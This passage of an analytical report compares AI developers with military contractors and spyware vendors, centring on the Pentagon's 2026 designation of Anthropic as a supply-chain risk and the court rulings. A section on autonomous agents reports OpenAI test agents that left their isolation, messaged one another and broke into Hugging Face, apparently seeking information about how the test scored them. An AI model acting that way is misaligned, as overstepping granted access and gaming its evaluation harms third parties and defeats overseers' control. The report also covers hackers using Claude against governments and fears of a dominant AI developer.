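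The power to withdraw models this quickly also gives Washington a kind of influence that Israel has had through NSO. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies who relied on the models. A foreign government that builds its defences on an American model must now consider that a Commerce secretary can withdraw it without giving a reason.

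## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 because it feared what foreigners could do with them. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with the company that February because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In response, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A court in California struck down one designation, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

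### The contract and its two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

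Anthropic's usage policy for the military was less restrictive than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

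In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and on killing without supervision. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a lawful programme could still be the kind of surveillance Anthropic feared. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

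On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's. He told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, a commentary by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls it confusing that OpenAI claimed the same safeguards the Pentagon had just rejected. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". This suggests that OpenAI relied on technical safeguards where Anthropic wanted contractual bans, which would explain how both companies' accounts could be true. But Amodei was criticising a rival, so his description is weaker evidence than the contract itself would be.

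### From ultimatum to designation

The Pentagon's doubts grew after an Anthropic executive asked one of its software vendors about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

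The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That would have stopped those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to defence, so it threatened the outside income that, in Kris's view, lets technology companies refuse the government.

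Michael wrote a four-page risk memo afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letters, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in different courts because the two laws provide different routes for review. On 26 March, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation on 3 June (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective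 Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, enacted in 2010 | Section 4713, enacted in 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
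| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation |
| Notice before exclusion | Required | Not required, given the need to act quickly |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands, by two votes to one |

Lin held that the 2010 law targets covert attacks, and that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary, even if officials find it arrogant. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. She saw no evidence that it had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

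Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government did not contest this evidence and instead cited the risk that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model in future, but it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It also admitted that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

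The D.C. Circuit's case concerned only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. The majority said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

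The majority relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests and on the uncertainty over the Maduro operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the models and could supply updates.

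The evidence of past failures is thin. The only refusals that Lin's order describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Lin also found that Anthropic could not enforce its military usage policy by technical means. This finding only partly contradicts the D.C. Circuit, because a company that cannot access a deployed model can still decide in training what the next one will refuse. Tests would catch many such refusals but could not cover every situation in a war.

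### Judge Henderson's dissent and the rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the words before "otherwise manipulate" limited the phrase to deceptive or subversive acts. Under a broader reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The statute's text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, and it added "extract data" to the list without mentioning motive. But "otherwise" suggests that manipulation should resemble the other items, and the majority's reading is very broad. The National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off customers who do not pay could now count as a supply-chain risk. Presumably, any AI developer that trains its model to refuse anything could too, including OpenAI if its safety layer works that way.

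According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one covering "every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That claim is hard to accept if the ruling covers ordinary software companies. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and the request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

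### Was it punishment for speech?

The US government may choose its suppliers but may not punish a company for criticising it. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but disagreed about whether that speech caused the exclusion.

Lin relied largely on the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk escalated partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth condemned the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in an announcement a day after Amodei's public statement. The D.C. Circuit replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any retaliation. In its view, the difference this time was that the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

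The D.C. Circuit took the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating after Anthropic's public criticism as a sign that the company's speech was not the problem. Lin thought the continued talks showed that it was, because officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have been close to signing a contract with it.

Lin's ruling is more persuasive about the ban on all commercial dealings, which the contract dispute cannot explain. The D.C. Circuit has a better case on the exclusion itself, because a department that requires every AI supplier to accept a term would probably have dropped one that refused, even politely. But the memo's complaints about the press are hard to explain if speech played no part.

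### May a supplier refuse a lawful use?

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders have to know in advance what their equipment will do. It isn't always clear what Anthropic's limits prohibit. A foreign intelligence search can collect data on many Americans before anyone would call it mass surveillance, and somebody has to decide where the line falls. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer would take it to mean that a company has to approve an operation.

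There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, which is that the military answers to elected officials and Anthropic does not. Wroe thinks it is defensible for the Pentagon to tell companies "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it", at least while the technology is at its present level and civilians oversee the military. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, it wanted the authority to decide borderline cases itself.

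Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decide what it sells. The Pentagon bought Claude with both limits in place, praised it and gave the company security clearance. A developer also knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, so a warning that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous killing is partly technical advice. The Defense Production Act gives the state a legal way to demand a product it needs. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but never did.

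Lin thought this threat was inconsistent with calling Anthropic a danger. It is inconsistent with believing that Anthropic was a saboteur, but a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and the D.C. Circuit reads the 2018 law as requiring only unreliability.

Few companies make frontier models, which weakens Anthropic's position. If all of them kept the same limits, they would be setting national defence policy without a vote, though by Hegseth's own account of the other vendors that had not happened. The Pentagon's position is weak because its argument mostly justifies changing supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with. Ending one contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors supply, which is a fair reason for a wider measure. But Lin noted that the memo never gave this reason and that ordinary procurement rules also cover subcontractors.

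### Compared with the blacklisting of NSO

The Commerce Department blacklisted NSO for what its clients did with Pegasus, and NSO's defence in court was that it had no say over their targets. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company tried to prevent certain uses of its models, including surveillance.

The two measures also affect different parts of a company's business. The Entity List limits what NSO can buy, while under the designation Anthropic loses the Pentagon as a customer and contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic can still buy what it needs and sell to everyone else. The 2023 executive order on spyware is a closer comparison because it also governs what agencies may use. That order rewards a vendor for policing its customers, whereas the 2018 law, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, lets the Pentagon exclude an AI developer for doing so.

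An official could defend both policies by arguing that the American government decides what counts as misuse. NSO's clients were foreign states spying on their critics, while Anthropic's client was a military answerable to Congress and American courts. But this defence depends on trusting the client to obey the law, and Poland's anti-corruption bureau also answered to a parliament and judges when it used Pegasus on the opposition's campaign chief.

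Anthropic had no clear way to undo the decision. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid designation by accepting the clause, but the government later told Lin that the company might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. She concluded that accepting the clause would not have prevented the designation. Anthropic got more from the courts than NSO has, because as an American company it could claim constitutional rights. Within seven months, two courts had examined the Pentagon's reasons in detail.

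The financial effects are harder to compare. NSO was losing money two years after its listing, while the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since its exclusion. But Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest measures since March, so Anthropic's growth is weak evidence of what Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings would have done. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

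## What the cases share and where AI developers differ

The table below lists the main cases, with Anthropic in the last row for comparison. "Punished" covers any government sanction, blacklisting, prosecution, penalty or exclusion.

| Firm | Who licensed it | Who used it | Who disowned it | Who punished it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRI | United States | Croatia | Nobody | Nobody | L-3 bought it in 2000 |
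| Executive Outcomes | Nobody | Angola, Sierra Leone | Nobody | South Africa outlawed its combat work in 1998 | Closed in January 1999 |
| Sandline | Nobody | Papua New Guinea, Sierra Leone's exiled president | Britain | Nobody; customs dropped its case | Closed in 2004 |
| Wagner | Nobody; its work was illegal at home | Russia, Mali, Central African Republic | Russia, until 2023 | United States, Britain | Leaders died in 2023; part of it survives in Africa |
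| Blackwater | Iraq, which said in 2007 that it was withdrawing the licence | US State Department | Nobody | United States, for export breaches | Changed its name |
| CACI | No licence at issue | US Army | Nobody | Nobody; a jury awarded three victims $42 million in 2024, but they lost it on appeal in 2026 | Still in business |
| CyberPoint, then DarkMatter | United States, for CyberPoint only | United Arab Emirates | Nobody | United States, three former staff | DarkMatter took over the project |
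| NSO Group | Israel | Poland, the Emirates and others | Nobody | United States | American investors bought it in 2025 |
| Intellexa | Greece, for one known export | Mostly unnamed customers | Greece denies using its spyware | United States; Greece convicted its founder | Still active in 2025 |
| Anthropic | United States required a licence for 18 days | US defence and intelligence agencies | Nobody | Pentagon excluded it | Still growing |

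### Patterns and exceptions

Britain and Russia disowned firms they had never licensed. The United States could not easily have done the same with MPRI, or Israel with NSO, because each had approved the work in writing. South Africa had never licensed Executive Outcomes either, but it dealt with the firm by changing the law rather than disowning it. Greece licensed an export of Intellexa's Predator but denied that any Greek state body used it.

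Governments have generally been harder on firms that worked for other governments than on their own contractors. The United States sanctioned or blacklisted Wagner, NSO and Intellexa, but it never charged Blackwater with the killings in Baghdad and took no action against CACI. NSO fits this pattern less well than the others because the FBI had paid for Pegasus, though the bureau says it did so only to test it. Anthropic does not fit the pattern at all, because the Pentagon punished it while American agencies were using Claude. The Pentagon's complaint was that Anthropic had tried to restrict its client, whereas the other firms got into trouble over what they or their clients had done, or for working without permission.

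Foreign sanctions closed none of these firms. Executive Outcomes and Sandline closed after losing customers and official tolerance. Several years of blacklistings, sanctions and visa bans do not seem to have deterred investors much either, since Lawfare reports that more Americans were backing spyware firms afterwards.

All of these firms became well known because something went wrong. Many contractors guard depots or train foreign soldiers without making the news, so the table can't be used to estimate how often a licensed firm causes trouble.

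### General-purpose products and civilian customers

NSO sells spyware to governments and has no civilian market to fall back on. Its revenue was about $240 million in 2020, the year before the United States blacklisted it. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $14 billion in February 2026, and Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so Anthropic had not yet earned these sums, but both are far larger than NSO's revenue. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, less than one per cent of the February figure.

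As a result, a measure against an AI developer affects many more bystanders. Blacklisting NSO mainly hurt NSO and its clients, while the June order against Anthropic deprived a company that makes legal software of one of its main tools. A developer also cannot easily remove the dangerous part of the product, because a model that is good at writing code will also be good at finding mistakes in it.

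*The AI Security Landscape*, a statement by the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as general-purpose models whose cyber capabilities continue a long trend. This is a fair description of how the developers built these models, though the forum has an interest in giving it, since general-purpose products usually face lighter rules than weapons.

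That description fits Anthropic's sale of Mythos less well. In April 2026 the company judged the preview version too dangerous for public release and gave it to about 50 chosen partners, according to Just Security. NSO says it also vets each customer for a product that can break into computers. Anthropic's partners were supposed to repair flaws and NSO's clients wanted to spy on people, but in both cases the seller had to trust the customer's stated purpose.

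Military work may also become more important to AI developers. Dubach reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year, about seven times its AI budget of the year before. Only part of that would go to the makers of frontier models. For now, though, a developer like Anthropic can lose the Pentagon as a customer and survive.

The economist Noah Smith thinks the civilian market is a poor reason to treat AI differently from weapons. His Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* compares AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to cars. Governments let people own cars, even though a driver can kill a crowd, because the economy depends on them. Smith accepts that AI has similar economic benefits, but suspects that governments have not regulated it like a weapon mainly because nobody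 has yet used an agent for a catastrophic attack. His argument is good on what ordinary users might do, but less helpful on military contracts, where the user is the state and already has weapons.

The spyware and AI industries also overlap. Spyware vendors exploited more zero-days in 2025 than any other group Google tracked, including states, according to Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*. Because AI makes zero-days cheaper to find, the article predicts that existing vendors will grow, new ones will enter the market and sanctions will hurt less, since vendors will have lower costs to recover. It also raises the possibility that governments will build their own tools and need the vendors less. If a vendor used a frontier model to find flaws, the AI developer would be helping to produce spyware without having a contract with the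 government that eventually used it.

For these reasons, the spyware comparison fits some of the developers' products better than it fits the companies. In April, Mythos was close to a controlled intrusion tool, but Anthropic as a whole is much more like a large software company.

### Monitoring a model and withdrawing it

MPRI could not take back what it had taught the Croatian army. An NSO client keeps its Pegasus system, but the system slowly stops working without maintenance. By contrast, a developer that hosts a model on its own servers can refuse the next request and look at earlier ones.

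AI developers have used this power against suspected misuse. According to the Atlantic Council, OpenAI suspended users connected with the Chinese technology group Alibaba in June 2026 because it suspected them of distillation, which means training a rival model on a frontier model's answers. That month Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had distilled Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's monitoring produced a far more detailed record than the State Department ever had of MPRI, but Anthropic had also answered millions of Alibaba's requests.

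The Atlantic Council sees the spyware trade as a warning about controls that depend on a company's name and location. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely links to China's military, but the sales were legal because the export rules for AI did not cover the subsidiaries.

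The comparison is good, but there is an important difference in who set up the foreign companies. Spyware sellers such as Intellexa did so to escape their home state's controls, while in the Singapore case the buyers did. An American AI developer would find it much harder to move abroad than Intellexa did, because it needs huge data centres and advanced chips whose export the United States controls. The analogy therefore supports the Atlantic Council's warning about hidden customers, but gives less reason to expect developers to move abroad.

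A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Uren (2026), in a cyber security newsletter, argued that open-weight models had already closed the gap with the frontier, which made the debate over access to Mythos "moot". That was probably an overstatement. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* described Chinese developers as months behind but catching up. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model. A general score is only a rough guide to hacking ability. Still, even a few months' lead would give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers could use an equally capable open-weight model.

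Hackers already use open models. TechRadar's *‘You want to control your own AI’* credits the Israeli firm Dream with detecting an attack in which Chinese hackers used such models to find flaws and break into Taiwanese government agencies, including the nuclear safety agency. Dream sells cyber defences, so it benefits from such stories. Because the models were open, no developer could have cut off the hackers' access.

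Shalev Hulio, who co-founded both NSO and Dream, now tells governments to own their models so that nobody can "wake up one day and shut their model". He has a commercial interest in this advice, since Dream has supplied more than a dozen countries. But NSO's history illustrates the risk, as Saudi Arabia's Pegasus system reportedly began to fail when its Israeli licence lapsed. A government that follows his advice would also escape the developer's monitoring. Anthropic similarly cannot see, alter or shut down the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery.

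A developer's ability to monitor and withdraw a model depends on how it sells the model. This ability is greatest with ordinary online customers and smallest with armed forces, whose misuse could do the most harm.

### Who has the expertise

The military contractors of the 1990s mostly sold skills that armies had taught them. Spyware firms also recruited from the state, as Intellexa's founder and the hackers of Project Raven show. Home states still employed many people who understood the work, though governments rarely asked them to check it.

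AI developers did not get their main capability from the state. Kris contrasts this with the twentieth century, when the US government played a key role in developing radar, microelectronics, satellite navigation and the internet. He uses this history to argue against the usual comparison with contractors. Scholars of contracting worry that states avoid accountability by handing their own functions to companies, but Kris thinks states are now "insourcing" abilities from companies. For example, soldiers still launch the weapon but may rely on a company's software and servers to aim it.

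A reported arrangement between Anthropic and the National Security Agency fits this description. According to The Next Web, about six Anthropic engineers work inside the agency to adapt Mythos, and unnamed sources said the model could be used against networks in countries including China and Iran. If the report is right, the agency needed Anthropic's staff even though the Defense Department, which the agency belongs to, had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security makes the broader point that the US government depends on a company it is openly at odds with.

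Powerful suppliers are not new. Kris mentions the British East India Company, and Common Dreams reports that the historian William Dalrymple has compared it with today's large technology firms, and that its army peaked at over 200,000 soldiers, twice the size of England's. AI developers have no soldiers, but they may be able to build what a state cannot. Many states that bought spyware, such as Ethiopia, could not have built it themselves. The United States may now be in a similar position with frontier AI, which is unusual because it has some of the world's best intelligence services. However, Kris concedes that the shift towards companies can be overstated and that states probably still lead in cryptography. The US government can also test a frontier model without being able to build one.

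Governments also have a choice of suppliers. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable and says the leading developers have been only months apart. She fears that this will change if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then become a vast gap in capability. The leading company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

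Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Smith quotes, argues that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, the United States cannot tolerate a private company that decides how the military may use it. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys the company or removes its chief executive. Smith agrees and sees no option other than submitting to the state or trying to overthrow it.

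This choice is too stark. Thompson admits that current models do not rival the US military, so his argument depends on what they may become. Private contractors already run American nuclear weapons laboratories, but the government owns the weapons and decides whether to use them. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon find another supplier, which a company trying to control the military would be unlikely to do. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith also quotes, accepts that private firms probably should not set policy limits on the armed forces. But he thinks the government should have just cancelled the contract, and that threatening Anthropic's business undermined private property.

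Wagner's mutiny is the best precedent for the danger Cotra and Thompson describe. Wagner mutinied even though it depended on the Russian army for ammunition and had no technology that the army lacked. An AI developer with a decisive technical lead, which none has at present, would depend less on the state than Wagner did.

### Agents that act without instructions

Someone in a client government chose each Pegasus target, even when NSO's system did almost everything else.

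In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for information about how the test scored them.

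OpenAI both built and ran the agents in this case, so there was no client to blame. But nobody picked the target the way a Polish official chose a politician's phone. US computer crime law mostly punishes intentional unauthorised access. If nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, prosecutors would struggle to bring such a charge, although victims could still argue that the company was negligent.

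US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that responsibility lies with the people and organisations that deploy AI systems, according to a comment by Donald McFarlane of the security firm Xcape in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*. McFarlane agrees, but would divide responsibility according to each party's control, intent and duty of care, which would make OpenAI answerable as both developer and operator. Responsibility is harder to divide in a military operation. A Fudan University commentary raises the question of how to share it when a company such as Palantir builds a model into software that soldiers use. The model's developer, Palantir, other contractors, the operator and the commander may each have influenced the result.

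The contractor cases are a better guide than the spyware ones to the problem of agents that go beyond their task. Governments and firms already know this problem from hired people, who have often acted without instructions or against them. i-Soon's staff broke into targets on their own initiative, and Blackwater's team ignored an order before the Nisour Square shootings. But the usual ways of controlling people do not work on software. Courts could imprison Blackwater's guards, and the fear of prison or of losing a career restrains many contractors. An AI agent fears neither, so only the company or its employees can be held responsible for what it does. US prosecutors never charged Blackwater itself with the killings, which suggests that holding a company responsible may be harder than jailing its staff.

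Criminals and spies may have good reasons to keep a person in control of their AI agents. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, points out that an agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can expose its operator to arrest. This may constrain states less, because their hackers are often out of reach of foreign police. Having a reason to keep control also does not rule out accidents, since OpenAI had every reason to keep its agents contained and failed.

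Csernatoni and Pawlak, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that tracing responsibility becomes much harder when machines carry out a large operation for a small number of people. NSO's clients had to choose phones one by one, but an AI agent could attack far more targets than a person could review, so even an honest operator might not know whom its system had hacked.

### Open contracts and deniability

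Russia hired Wagner while denying any connection with it, whereas the US government's dealings with AI developers have mostly been public, and it has argued about Anthropic's contract in two courts. The developers are open about the relationship too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) examined nine AI companies that work on defence and found that their annual spending on defence lobbying had risen from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the companies and their employees to members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60 per cent between 2022 and 2024. These sums are small beside those of the largest defence contractors, but public lobbying makes it harder for a government to deny its ties to a firm.

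The August 2026 programme for hacking foreign criminals is also public. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* compares it to privateering, in which states commissioned private ships to attack their enemies. The comparison suggests open authorisation rather than deniability, because a privateer carried a letter of marque, a government document authorising its attacks. The article still warns that such programmes will increase ambiguity between states and weaken accountability. It notes that China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law, which covers the use of civilians and civilian resources, 16 days after the American memorandum. Passing a law is also a public way for a state to claim private firms' help.

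A government can disclose a contract with an AI developer and still keep secret how it uses the model. An Anthropic executive had to ask another company what Claude had done in a military operation, and the report about engineers at the National Security Agency came from unnamed sources. In both cases the government kept details secret without denying that it worked with Anthropic. If a foreign government blamed the United States for a hack carried out with Mythos, the contract with Anthropic would make a denial harder to believe.

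A state that wants deniability could get it more easily by having hackers use a commercial model as ordinary customers. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how China-linked groups used Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025, in the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. The hackers needed accounts but no government contract. The state would have to disown only the hackers, as China did with i-Soon. But using a hosted model leaves records with a foreign company, which in this case published its findings. Running an open-weight model on the hackers' own computers would leave no such records.

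Autonomous agents could also give governments a new way to deny responsibility. Suppose a company in the August programme has written approval to disrupt one criminal group, and its agent goes on to damage a hospital in a third country. The United States could say it had not ordered this. That denial might fail in law, because a state with effective control over an operation can be responsible even when those acting for it ignore instructions. But it could still be useful in a crisis if the other government preferred not to retaliate, as American officers did over Wagner in Syria. It would also be more believable than most denials, since the Hugging Face incident shows that such accidents happen.

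### Whether an AI developer's staff take part in war

Mouratidi's *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* gives the most detailed comparison of AI developers with private military companies and conventional arms makers. She asks what is new, and begins with the Vietnam War, when IBM reportedly sent 250 employees to South-East Asia to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the US military.

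Mouratidi finds that the law treats AI developers and private military companies similarly. No treaty binds either directly, so both work under voluntary codes and the duties of the states that hire them. Military AI would arguably count as "operational and logistical support" under the International Code of Conduct, but she agrees with Lubin (2025), in *AI Broke the Code*, that the code was written mostly with armed people in mind. Lubin wants to keep the code and extend it to firms such as Anduril, an American maker of autonomous drones and surveillance towers. Bernard (2025), in *Private security in the digital era*, also thinks the existing rules need revisiting, because technology companies are changing what counts as a security provider. Lubin and Bernard both accept the comparison with military contractors as a starting point, though Lubin asks whether states should outsource some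 of this work at all.

The comparison is harder on the question of whether the company's employees may lawfully be attacked. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. For a supplier, the usual test is whether the person's work causes harm in "one causal step" or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.

An engineer who trains a model in peacetime is not taking part in any war. Mouratidi thinks that maintaining an existing system during a conflict would probably not meet the test either. Even on a broader reading, she sees a plausible case only for "forward deployed engineers", who work alongside the armed forces. The engineers reportedly adapting Mythos inside the National Security Agency could come close to this if they helped to prepare a particular attack during an armed conflict, but nothing in the report says that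 they do.

She draws a parallel with malware. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, discusses a person who develops malware and supplies it to someone else. The experts could not agree whether this was direct participation in hostilities when the supplier clearly knew that the buyer would use the malware to conduct attacks but did not know the precise target. A spyware vendor in wartime is in a similar position, though spying on a phone is not necessarily an attack in the legal sense. A company that sells a general-purpose model knows even less, since most of its customers will never attack anyone. The experts' disagreement about the malware supplier therefore suggests that the company's ordinary staff remain protected civilians.

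Arms factories can be lawful targets even if their workers are not, and Mouratidi says the same could apply to technology companies' buildings and networks. She cites Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres, which seem to have been a response to the company's part in American and Israeli targeting. NSO's servers could also be lawful targets in a war. But because AI is general-purpose, a data centre that runs it may also serve hospitals, shops and banks, so attacking it would put many more civilians at risk.

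Arms makers differ from AI developers in other ways. Governments control arms exports from the top down, which Mouratidi thinks suits military AI badly because a system combines algorithms, data and models from many public and private bodies in several countries. States must also review new weapons, including those that use AI, to check that they are lawful. What a model does depends on the data its makers chose and on what it inferred from that data, so a lawyer reviewing it has to examine its design, as with a missile, and also judge decisions that the company made long before the military saw the product.

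Mouratidi concludes that the importance of these early design decisions is new, and so is the continuing work that AI needs after delivery. Armed forces mostly use frozen models, which do not learn on their own, so somebody has to check their performance and retrain them as the war changes. Some states would like to take over that work but lack the expertise, so buying military AI is closer to buying a service than a weapon.

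Her point about design is stronger than her point about maintenance. Pegasus also needed constant updates, and NSO's staff could enter the Polish system remotely to provide them. Spyware firms have had this kind of continuing relationship with clients for years, though it looks new compared with the sale of a tank or a rifle. Design decisions set AI developers apart, because a developer can build its own view of acceptable conduct into a model. The American appeals court thought this so important that it treated training Claude to refuse tasks as a form of manipulation.

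Mouratidi also suggests that companies may be making law as well as following it, as social media companies do when they decide what people may say online. She worries that, where courts seldom rule on military AI, a company's practice could become the accepted standard for lawful conduct. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was a small example, since it set a limit that American law did not. But the limit depended on the Pentagon's consent, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic rather than accept it.

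## Rules for AI developers drawn from these precedents

Limiting military use of AI without depending on the Pentagon's consent requires an outside body with some power over the developer, its customer or both. Governments have tried licences, blacklists, purchasing rules, lawsuits and codes of conduct with private military companies and spyware firms. Versions of all five now exist or are under discussion for AI developers.

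### Licensing by customer or country

Export licences gave home states some control over who bought spyware and military services, but much less over how the buyers used them. Israel reportedly used its licences to keep Estonia and Ukraine from using Pegasus against Russia, so they worked quite well when its own interests were at stake. Karpf calls the licences "paper shields" because NSO Group and Candiru both had them while their clients were spying on journalists, but that slightly overstates their weakness.

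An AI licence would require a developer to get permission before letting particular foreign customers, or anyone in particular countries, use a model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic was a crude version of this. A month earlier, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, although President Trump had set out on his first day to free AI from government constraints.

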